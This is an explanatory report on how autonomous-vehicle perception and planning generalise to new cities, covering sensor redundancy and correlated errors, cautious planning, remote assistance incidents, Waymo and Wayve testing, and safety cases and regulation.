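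Part of the appeal is that separate channels need much less testing. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* aims for no more than one dangerous perception error in a billion hours. To test the whole system directly, a company would need at least a billion hours of driving, which is about what 3.3 million American drivers do in a year. The paper instead proposes three separately built subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The car then misses a danger only if at least two of them miss it:

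chance of missing a danger ≤ 3 × c × p²

Here p is the highest failure rate of any subsystem, and c is a limit on how far the subsystems' failures depart from independence (1 if they are independent). Including false alarms as well as misses doubles the limit to 6 × c × p². If each subsystem makes each type of error at most once in 100,000 hours and c is 1, the limit is 0.6 errors in a billion hours. Engineers could then test each subsystem over roughly 100,000 hours.

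Mobileye applies the same principle to its two channels, stating that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of each channel's chance of missing it. It validates each channel offline, but counts a perception error only if it inevitably leads to a crash, a much stricter definition than mAP uses. If the channels are independent, this test would be far more informative about safety than the benchmarks are.

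Mobileye expects the sensors' errors to be nearly independent because the sensors work on different physical principles. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog and heavy rain impair both cameras and lidar, but Mobileye argues in its 2017 paper that their errors will differ. The camera may miss a car, while the lidar may detect an object that isn't there because its beam reflects off particles in the air. The argument for a small c is plausible, but Mobileye supports it with examples rather than a measurement.

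Mobileye has since added a second requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that a system must eliminate unreasonable risks as well as achieve a good average time between failures. This matters for expansion because a shared failure that occurs in only one new city would barely change the average for a large fleet.

### The objection from correlated errors

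Gottschalk and colleagues' formula shows how strict the requirement for independence is. Combining it with Mobileye's definition of c gives

c = 1 + ρ / p

If each subsystem fails once in 100,000 hours, a correlation of only 0.01 makes c about 1,000. The more reliable the subsystems are, the smaller the correlation must be for the product rule to hold.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates that two independent channels would fail together with a probability of 4 in 10 billion, which it describes as 50,000 times better than a human driver. Those figures imply that each channel alone has a failure probability of 2 in 100,000, about the same as the human's. A correlation of 0.01 between the channels' failures would make the pair only about 100 times better than the human, which is still a large improvement but far less than independent channels would provide.

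Correlation between subsystems also shrinks the savings in testing. Under their most favourable assumptions, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a direct test of a perception system would require 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but two with a correlation of 0.01 would require 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough would take roughly as much data as the direct test.

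The team also measured how strongly errors correlated between pairs of neural networks that classify small images. When both networks were trained on the same data, the correlation was about 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.74 for photographs. Separate training data lowered these figures to about 0.58 and 0.65, while a different network design made almost no difference. The team could reduce the correlation to zero by training the networks to make different mistakes, but this made each network less accurate.

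These results don't transfer directly to cars, because both networks in a pair received the same image. The team imitated different sensors by giving the networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough for the savings that independence would allow. A camera and a lidar differ much more than two views of a digit do, so their correlation could be lower still.

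Software engineers had a similar problem when several teams wrote the same program separately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which such programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and a few types of mistake caused most of the joint failures. Programmers with the same training tend to misread a specification in the same way. The paper also cites later work showing that several versions can be worth having even if their failures are not independent.

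A new city could increase the shared part for the same reason. If a company trains its camera and lidar software on drives from the same cities, neither program's training data will include a type of vehicle found only in the new city. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, the training data affected the correlation more than the network design did.

The University of Illinois' *Verifiable Safety* criticizes neural networks that decide in a single step whether an object exists and what type it is, because a mistake about the type can make the system overlook the object. One safeguard is a lidar channel that only checks whether something solid is in the lane. It could stop the car for an unfamiliar vehicle without identifying it, and it would be less likely to miss the same objects as the camera, especially in a city where things look different.

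### Do cameras and lidar miss the same objects?

The most direct evidence comes from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of the 187,544 labelled objects each found. The first two columns of the table add up their results, and the third multiplies those two rates to give the rate expected if the two detectors' results were independent.

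| Distance from the car | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Overall, the two detectors missed 31.2% of the objects together, about 1.5 times as many as expected if their misses were independent (a correlation of about 0.40). Distance explains part of this, since faraway objects are harder for both to detect. But even within 10 m, joint misses were 1.8 times as common as expected, with a correlation of about 0.16. Concealment is another likely cause. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) reports that camera and lidar detectors all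 do better when more of an object is visible.

The sensors still complement each other. The lidar detector found 22.4% of objects that the camera detector missed, and the camera detector found 8.6% that the lidar detector missed. The camera helped most with small objects. Only the camera detector found 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

These miss rates are far higher than a robotaxi could tolerate, because the test includes distant and partly hidden objects and judges each frame separately. The 0.40 figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the correlation between dangerous misses in a real fleet. But the results are still evidence against assuming that the correlation is zero just because the sensors are different.

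Some shared failures start outside the detectors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that delay or freeze the data before the system combines it. Other faults arise when an outside disturbance coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor. These can look like an ordinary cluttered scene, so the system may accept false or misplaced objects as real. Benchmarks recorded with well-maintained sensors would contain few such cases.

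### Shared misses in a new city

No published study appears to have measured how often camera and lidar detectors miss the same objects in a city absent from their training data. Cao, Jaber and colleagues don't report results for Boston and Singapore separately, and their detectors had trained on both cities.

In their closest result, Cao, Jaber and colleagues trained a separate model on nuScenes to predict which of the two detectors would find an object, based on features such as its distance, size and type. Without retraining, this model kept about 90% of its accuracy on KITTI, a German dataset, and on the Waymo Open Dataset from the United States. They conclude that the pattern of misses reflects the geometry of the sensors, which would help a company that moves the same sensors to a new city. But the comparison doesn't show whether the detectors both miss the same object more often in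 one place than in another.

Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly easily with academic detectors. They could train one camera detector and one lidar detector on Boston alone, test both in Boston and Singapore, and count the objects that both miss. Joint misses are common enough in nuScenes that researchers could get a first answer from its existing labels. Testing a commercial system would require much more data. If both sensors miss the same 100 relevant objects in a million, a company would have to check about 100,000 to find 10 joint misses.

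Logging disagreements between sensors can reveal a pedestrian that the camera misses and the lidar detects, but not one that both miss. The company would have to find those shared errors another way, such as by having people label the recordings or by checking whether the pedestrian appears in later frames.

For this reason, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) requires engineers to show that the channels are independent, or to include the dependence in their statistical model, before they reduce the amount of testing. Gottschalk and colleagues doubt that testing weakly correlated subsystems is workable when conditions change with time and place. A company that depends on two channels should at least repeat the check for dependence in every new city, even if neither channel's offline score has fallen. If each sensor still misses 1 object in 1,000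 but the share of those misses with a common cause rises from 10% to 30%, the number of objects that both sensors miss rises from 101 to 301 per million.

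## Can cautious driving and remote help make up for weaker perception?

Cautious driving can make up for slow or vague perception, because a slower car has more time to detect things and needs less room to stop. It helps much less with a road user the system never detects. Remote help has a similar limit, because staff respond to requests from the car, and the car doesn't request help with a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

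### What a slower car gains

In the earlier example, a parked van hides a pedestrian until the car is 25 m away. At 40 km/h the car needs 16 m to stop, which leaves the detector about 8 frames before the car must brake. At 30 km/h it needs only 10 m, which leaves about 18 frames. If the detector misses a random 15% of frames, slowing from 40 to 30 km/h cuts the chance that it never detects the pedestrian in three frames in a row from 4.7% to 0.04%. At 40 km/h with a 5% miss rate, that chance was 0.4%, so driving 10 km/h slower more than offsets a tripling of the miss rate.

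If the detector instead misses the same 3% of pedestrians in every frame, the extra frames don't help. The car still hits those pedestrians, but at 30 km/h instead of 40, which does less harm.

A planner has other ways to trade time for safety. It can leave longer gaps. When it can't classify an object, it can assume the object is the least predictable thing it might be, so the car yields to a bin in case it is a child. It can also choose a route that avoids a difficult junction, or the company can exclude that junction from the operational design domain. As a last resort, the car can stop.

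### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is Mobileye's attempt to turn a driver's legal duty of care into distances that software can check. For a car following another in the same lane, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the minimum safe gap as

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − v_f² / (2 × B)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The paper leaves the limits on braking and acceleration to regulators, so the values below are only examples.

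| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the following car | 40 or 80 km/h |
| v_f | Speed of the car in front | Same as v_r |
| ρ | Response time of the following car | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the following car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Weakest braking of the following car after that | 6 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking expected from the car in front | 8 m/s² |

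The first three terms add up to the distance the following car needs to stop in the worst case. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

At 40 km/h: 5.56 + 0.25 + 12.22 − 7.72 = 10.3 m

At 80 km/h: 11.11 + 0.25 + 44.94 − 30.86 = 25.4 m

Mobileye proves that a car never hits the one in front if it starts with a safe gap and brakes at b or harder, after the response time, whenever the gap becomes too small. But the proof holds only if the front car stays within its assumed limits. At 80 km/h, the safe gap is 25.4 m if the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², so a car following at that distance could hit one that brakes at 10 m/s², which requires 31.6 m. Raising B, the hardest braking assumed for the front car, gives more protection but requires longer gaps. With no limit on B, the safe gap is the same as behind a stationary car, or 56.3 m at 80 km/h. Mobileye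 rejects this because traffic could not flow normally. A value of B that suits one city could also be too low in another where drivers brake harder.

The formula also depends on perception for its inputs. Suppose the front car is travelling at 60 km/h but the software estimates 80 km/h. The robotaxi will accept a gap of 25.4 m when it needs 38.9 m. If the software doesn't detect the front car, it can't use the formula to keep a safe gap.

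RSS also defines safety as not causing a crash. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS, but a crash rate would still include the collision.

### Slowing down for a blocked view

A planner can protect people it hasn't detected if it has detected what is hiding them. It needs reasonable limits on what might emerge. Assuming that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed would be safest, but Mobileye's paper describes this as far too defensive.

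*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) simulated a car approaching an intersection where a pedestrian might be hidden. The estimated probability of staying safe for ten seconds was higher if the car started further away or at a lower speed. The planner in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) prepares two paths at once, one that makes good progress and a more cautious fallback. At a simulated intersection with dense traffic and a blocked view, the car slowed down, then accelerated through.

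This sort of caution can slow a car considerably. *OnCue* (2026) includes a planner that allows for possible hidden hazards near parked vehicles and crossing lanes. To make an ordinary planner cover the same median distance in four seconds when no hidden road user was present, the researchers had to cut its desired speed to 30% of the usual value.

Hidden hazards also remain harder to avoid than visible ones. In one set of deliberately difficult tests in *OnCue*, the PDM-Closed planner collided 49.8% of the time when the hazard was hidden and 32.1% when it was visible.

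In a new city, a weak detector can also miss a pedestrian who is in plain view. The planner then has no cue to slow down, such as a parked van that might hide someone, so it treats the road as clear.

### Planning with uncertain predictions

Many planners receive a single predicted path for each road user. An uncertainty-aware planner instead receives a range of possible positions and keeps further away when that range is wide. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, built one that works in three steps:

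1. For each road user and each future moment, the prediction model supplies a bell-shaped distribution of positions.
2. The planner draws an ellipse that contains the road user's centre with a chosen probability p, and enlarges it to allow for the size of both vehicles.
3. The planner looks for a smooth path along the route that stays outside all of these regions.

If the prediction is equally uncertain in every direction, the ellipse is a circle with radius

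r = σ × √(−2 × ln(1 − p))

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted position. For p = 95%, a σ of 0.3 m gives a radius of 0.7 m. If σ triples to 0.9 m in an unfamiliar city, the radius grows to 2.2 m and the car automatically leaves more room.

Shah and colleagues paired this planner with three prediction methods in nuPlan, a driving simulation in which other vehicles react. Trajectron++ and HAICU use the same basic network, but HAICU can also use the detector's uncertainty about whether an object is, for example, a pedestrian or a cyclist. The third method assumes that every road user keeps a constant velocity. The table shows the results for eight-second plans. The displacement error is for the best of five predictions, and progress is relative to a human expert.

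| Prediction method | Displacement error | Progress | Time to collision | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 4.71 m | 0.43 | 1.19 s | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 5.70 m | 0.68 | 2.52 s | 0.79 |
| Constant velocity | 3.87 m | 0.77 | 1.69 s | 0.72 |

HAICU predicted positions less accurately than Trajectron++ but led to much better driving. Shah and colleagues attribute the better driving to HAICU's better uncertainty estimates. If they are right, a rise in displacement error in a new city matters less when the model's estimated uncertainty also rises.

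The evidence is limited, though, because HAICU's lead over constant velocity is within the margin of error. nuPlan also doesn't provide the detector's uncertainty about object types, which HAICU was designed to use, so HAICU's advantage must have come from its training on another dataset.

The team also tested whether more caution would help by scaling HAICU's uncertainty up and down. Cutting the variance to a quarter, which halves the radius, traded safety for progress in the familiar way: progress rose from 0.60 to 0.70, but the time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. But multiplying the variance by five lowered the driving score from 0.73 to 0.64 without lengthening the time to collision, so larger margins were not reliably safer.

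*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) reports a larger benefit from a planner that accounts for uncertainty about other road users' intentions, their future paths and the car's own position. The new planner had no collisions in 100 simulated trials, while a planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 36% of trials and another uncertainty-aware method in 10%. With only 100 trials, the new planner's true collision rate could be as high as about 3.6%.

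These methods work only if the uncertainty estimates are realistic. A model trained in one city can make errors in another while reporting low uncertainty, and the planner will then leave too little room. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner has no predicted position to draw an ellipse around.

### What remote staff can do

A robotaxi can request help from a person when its software can't resolve a situation. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so.

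Waymo's letter describes a similar arrangement. A car sends a specific question, and an available person with the right training answers it. Staff don't watch the cars continuously. Their tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving itself and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives, and it can also reject the advice.

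Tesla gives its staff more control. According to Tesla's letter, they can steer a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

Waymo doesn't use remote staff to avoid imminent collisions because their help would arrive too late. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way transmission time of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to its centres abroad. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers less than 3 m in either time. But the remote worker also has to look at the scene and decide, so the full exchange takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo. In three seconds the car covers 33 m, twice its stopping distance.

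When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, a remote agent helped with the aftermath but had no part in the braking. The car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but still hit the child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

Remote help works better when a car has already stopped safely and needs to know whether to continue, but wrong advice can still undo a correct decision to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus on January 12, 2026. A remote agent in Michigan was asked whether the bus had active signals and answered "No", although its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out.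 The car then drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that this incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. It also found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of a robotaxi's safety record depends on remote help, or whether a car needs more of it in a new city.

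### Stopping and being struck from behind

A stopped car can't hit a pedestrian, but it can block an ambulance or leave its passengers in a live traffic lane. If it brakes suddenly or unexpectedly, the driver behind can hit it.

Waymo's published crash counts by type give some evidence about this last drawback. The table compares its crashes through June 2026 with the number expected at the human benchmark rate over the same distance.

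| Crash type and outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear, airbag deployed | 57 | 34 | 41% |
| Front-to-rear, injury reported | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Intersection, airbag deployed | 241 | 12 | 95% |
| Intersection, injury reported | 404 | 15 | 96% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. These figures count every crash regardless of fault and include crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle in front, so they don't establish that Waymo's cars brake too much and cause other drivers to run into them.

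Another possible explanation is that Waymo's cars rarely hit anyone from behind, but other drivers hit them from behind about as often as they hit the average human's car. Waymo's benchmark counts vehicles that crash, and a typical front-to-rear crash involves one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so about half of the 169 vehicles in the benchmark should be struck vehicles. If Waymo's cars were struck at that average rate and never struck anyone from behind, Waymo would have about 85 front-to-rear injury crashes, close to the 88 it had. The same calculation for airbag crashes gives about 29, and the difference from the actual count of 34 could be due to chance.

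The smaller reduction would therefore fit if Waymo's caution prevented nearly all the crashes in which its own car would hit another, without changing how often others hit it. Other explanations could fit the same totals. For example, Waymo's cars might still hit some vehicles but be hit less often than human drivers' cars. To tell which is right, researchers could use the written descriptions in Waymo's federal crash reports to sort the crashes by which vehicle hit the other. They would also need to know how often other drivers hit human-driven taxis, which stop for passengers as robotaxis do.

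The intersection figures don't isolate the effect of caution either. Sensors that cover every direction and a driver that never gets drunk or distracted could account for much of the 95% reduction.

The count also leaves out some of the harm caution can cause. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touches its car, so if a robotaxi stops abruptly and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash isn't counted. The same rule applies to human drivers.

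### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Perception worked in most cases, but the requests overwhelmed the staff.

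Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At around 5 pm, requests for remote help rose far above their usual level and responses slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo had been returning cars to its depot since about 3 pm because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 pm, it suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

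Delays can grow quickly once requests for remote help arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose cars send 50 requests a minute and staff can answer 40. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and the next car waits seven and a half minutes. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough when requests are spread out, but may be too few if hundreds of cars need help at once.

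Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo reported only 829 cars in the area in its filing, so some must have stopped more than once. The total also includes ordinary traffic delays, not just stops caused by dark traffic signals. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

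The consequences were still serious, though a crash rate would not include them. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the driving, but the service's design also contributed because it let one event weaken several safeguards at once. The outage created the confusing intersections and the flood of requests. It also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and remote assistance needs a data connection. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis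 were blocking others, so freeing one car could require moving another first. This kind of common-cause failure can also affect maps and sensors.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having lost power, so that cars there send confirmation requests less often. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", but they became a source of risk at a larger scale.

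A new city could strain the same system more gradually. If perception is less certain there, cars will probably request help more often from staff who also serve other cities. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that requests per mile have fallen over time, but it keeps the figures for each city confidential. An accuracy drop could therefore lead to more requests and longer waits in a new city without visibly changing the number of crashes.

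## What do local data and testing change before launch?

Operators would rarely deploy the model tested in a zero-shot benchmark unchanged. Before a launch, companies usually collect local data, adjust the software and test it in stages. This can remove many of the common errors behind an offline drop, especially errors about road layout. But the testing covers too few miles to show that serious crashes will be rare.

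### From the first drive to public service

Waymo (2023) says it starts in an unfamiliar city with a small fleet that people drive manually. The cars then drive themselves with a specialist on board who reports anything unusual. Meanwhile, engineers run the software in a virtual replica of the city to measure how well it generalizes. In Tokyo, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu have driven the cars manually since April 2025, on both main roads and narrow local streets, to collect local data for Waymo.

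The stages in the table come from Waymo's accounts. The other two columns are inferences from how each kind of test works.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving and mapping | Unfamiliar signs and layouts, and the model's errors on local recordings | How errors build up when the model drives |
| Autonomous driving with a specialist | Awkward or unsafe driving in ordinary traffic | Crashes that the specialist prevents |
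| Simulation | Responses to many versions of a known danger | Dangers that nobody thought to simulate |
| Driverless trips for employees | Cars that get stuck or often need remote help | Rare events and the effects of a large fleet |
| Public service, at first by invitation | Busy hours, passengers' behaviour and some rarer events | Events too rare to have happened yet |

In the first stage, a company can run its own cross-city benchmark by testing its current software on the recordings from the new city. Waymo compares new cities with a baseline, but its announcement of its five-city expansion doesn't include the baseline or the results.

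The simulations focus on conflicts with other road users. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), engineers assemble scenarios for the operational design domain, run the new software on them, and count simulated collisions and serious injuries. They also report how the domain differs from earlier ones and which scenarios they had to add.

Waymo then expands the service gradually. Employees are the first riders in Denver, and a Waymo representative told The Colorado Sun (2026) that the company must meet internal targets for safety and ride quality before it opens service to the public there. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo began inviting riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and admitted everyone in August. By then nearly 150,000 people had ridden in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston.

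Waymo did some of its preparation for the Denver launch elsewhere, with winter training in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York (Quartz, 2026). The system can learn about snow from such trips, but it can't learn which lane markings get covered in Denver.

### Adapting a planner with only a map

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* measures how much local information can help a planner. Its method, NOMAD, needs a map of the new city's lanes, the speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density, but no recordings of anyone driving there. For a move from Boston to Singapore, it works as follows:

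1. A planner learns to imitate human drivers from 3,200 recorded Boston scenes.
2. A simulator places cars on the Singapore map and gives each one a destination, which produces 25,600 practice scenes.
3. Copies of the planner drive all the cars. Each car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
4. The training adjusts the planner to earn more points, with a penalty for departing from its original, human-like behaviour:

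training objective = points earned − 0.08 × difference from the Boston planner

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* then tested the planner in closed-loop simulation on nine-second Singapore scenes. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time.

| Planner tested in Singapore | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 19% |
| Boston planner, zero-shot | 42% |
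| Planner that imitates 3,200 Singapore recordings | 55% |
| Human drivers' recorded movements, converted to the simulator's controls | 88% |
| Boston planner adapted with NOMAD | 87–94% |

The range for NOMAD covers versions that balance success against human-like driving in different ways.

Most of the 50-point gain must come from a better way of training rather than from closing a gap between cities, because the planner that imitated Singapore drivers succeeded only 13 percentage points more often than the Boston planner. To separate the two effects, the researchers also let the Boston planner practise in simulated Boston traffic. This improved its driving in Singapore, but much less than practice on the Singapore map did. The map therefore matters, but so does the chance to learn from mistakes, which a planner that only imitates recordings doesn't have.

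The failures show which kind of error the map removes. Some runs included both a collision and a road exit and are counted in both of the first two rows.

| Cause of failure | Boston to Singapore, before → after | Singapore to Boston, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 36.0% → 0.9% | 26.9% → 2.4% |
| Collided | 3.9% → 0.7% | 11.2% → 2.6% |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5% → 6.5% | 33.3% → 9.7% |
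| All failures | 57.7% → 7.7% | 63.3% → 13.6% |

In Singapore, road exits became 40 times rarer, and collisions about six times rarer. In one Boston scene, a car using the unadapted Singapore planner kept to the left and hit an oncoming car head-on. After adaptation, all the cars in the same scene kept to the right and reached their destinations.

This is strong evidence that zero-shot results exaggerate the planning errors that remain after preparation, but much weaker evidence that the adapted planner is safe. A collision in 0.7% of nine-second runs works out to about one crash every 21 minutes. The other cars in the main test used the same planner, so each car encountered traffic that behaved as it did. The researchers add that a map doesn't capture local driving customs and may leave out parking areas. They present NOMAD as an efficient way to adapt a planner, not as proof that one is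 ready for deployment.

The simulator also gave each car the true positions of nearby vehicles and road edges, so NOMAD did not address perception errors. Test-time adaptation of SparseDrive, which works from camera images, recovered at most about a third of the lost path accuracy, though that model had no local map.

### Wayve's road tests in new countries

Wayve has published more than most companies about moving a driving system between countries, but it nearly always reports results as multiples of an unspecified measure. Its cars learned to drive on the left in Britain. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, performance in the United States lagged at first, improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American data, and improved 40-fold after another 400 hours. The article describes the result as comparable to Wayve's performance in Britain. The company's press release,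 carried in Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, claims slightly less, saying that the system was "approaching" the British level.

| Place | Local training data | Result, according to Wayve |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Starting point |
| United States | 100 hours | 5 times better |
| United States | 500 hours, collected over 8 weeks | 40 times better, near the British level |
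| Germany | None | 3 times better than the first American result |
| Japan | About one month's collection | 2 times better than at first |

The Japanese result comes from UKTN (2025), which attributes it to the company's internal metric.

If the 40-fold gain is relative to Wayve's first American drives, its zero-shot driving was roughly 40 times worse in the United States than in Britain, and roughly 13 times worse in Germany than in Britain. On this estimate, the loss was large on real roads as well as in benchmarks. Wayve says that 500 hours of local data removed most of it.

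Readers can't infer much about safety from the result because it has no units. A 40-fold improvement could mean that a person has to take over every 40 miles instead of every mile, or every 40,000 miles instead of every 1,000.

Wayve published some offline results alongside its road results. Training on both British and American data lowered the model's offline error in every region, including Germany, where it had no local training data. Its pass rates in tests of American driving skills also rose as its American training data grew from 10 to 500 hours. The offline and road results moved in the same direction, which is encouraging. But the results cover only three countries and Wayve gave no absolute figures, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the two are related.

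Wayve sent one model to 90 cities in 90 days in the first three legs of a longer tour. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (Wayve, 2025) reports more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas, with no retraining between cities. Only 14% of the cities, about 13, were absent from all of Wayve's earlier data. For another 47%, Wayve had a small amount of data from carmakers or other fleets. Most of the 90 cities were therefore not zero-shot tests in the strict sense used for benchmarks. Wayve (2026) later announced that it had driven "zero-shot" in more than 500 cities in a year, and may have used the term as loosely there.

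The account of the 90 cities doesn't give miles, takeovers or crashes, so it shows that the model could operate in many places under supervision, but not how often it would have failed without it. Wayve's robotaxi services also begin with supervision. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) describes the London service, and The Next Web's *Uber, Wayve, and Nissan are bringing robotaxis to Tokyo* reports plans for a late 2026 pilot with a safety operator in each car.

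### What a safety case covers

The American standard UL 4600 defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) adopts this definition for Waymo. The definition implies that an argument about Phoenix doesn't automatically apply to Denver. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it repeats its readiness analysis before it expands into new areas, changes safety-relevant software or introduces a new vehicle.

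The analysis has twelve criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe. Several bear directly on a new city:

- *Collision avoidance* compares the software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in conflicts that other road users start.
- *Predicted collision risk* compares the expected crash rate, at each level of severity, with an adjusted human benchmark.
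- *Impeded progress* covers improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve.
- *High-severity assessment* checks whether the tests cover the foreseeable situations that could cause serious injuries, and how often engineers still discover new ones.

None of the twelve sets a minimum accuracy for perception or prediction. Engineers analyse failures of individual components, but they judge each failure by how likely it is and the worst harm it could plausibly cause. Reviewers also see a separate report of measures that show whether the software is improving from one version to the next. This report informs the decision but does not determine it. Offline accuracy would fit naturally there.

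A good reason not to set a fixed minimum mAP is that it would ignore a car's other sensors. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians may be tolerable if an independent lidar channel finds nearly all of them, but dangerous if it works alone. However, outsiders could check an accuracy threshold, while they can't check Waymo's judgement because the company doesn't publish its numerical targets. The people who recommend and approve each release all work for Waymo, as does the separate team that writes the safety case.

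Approval also includes deciding how to launch. Waymo can leave certain conditions out of the operational design domain, release software gradually, and limit the miles the fleet drives in each city. Favarò and colleagues give the example of rain that is within the approved range but heavier in one city than another. Waymo could then allow fewer miles in the wetter city.

A mileage limit reduces the harm if the prediction was wrong, although it doesn't make the car safer. If the true rate is 5 injury crashes per million miles, a limit of 100,000 miles keeps the expected number of injury crashes to 0.5.

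### What regulators ask for

European and United Nations safety rules also apply to the whole system. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, and UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Unlike the UN regulation, the EU regulation requires acceptance criteria specific to the operational design domain, so a larger domain could require different criteria.

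In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves the domain, and it approved a larger one for Waymo on November 21, 2025. Waymo then asked a second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

Britain created a permit for driverless taxi services in May 2026, but the London service that runs on Wayve's software did not apply for one. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the service's cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. The driver's presence is therefore not evidence that Wayve's software failed a safety test. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for consent to driverless services, including road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and the cars' interaction with emergency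 services.

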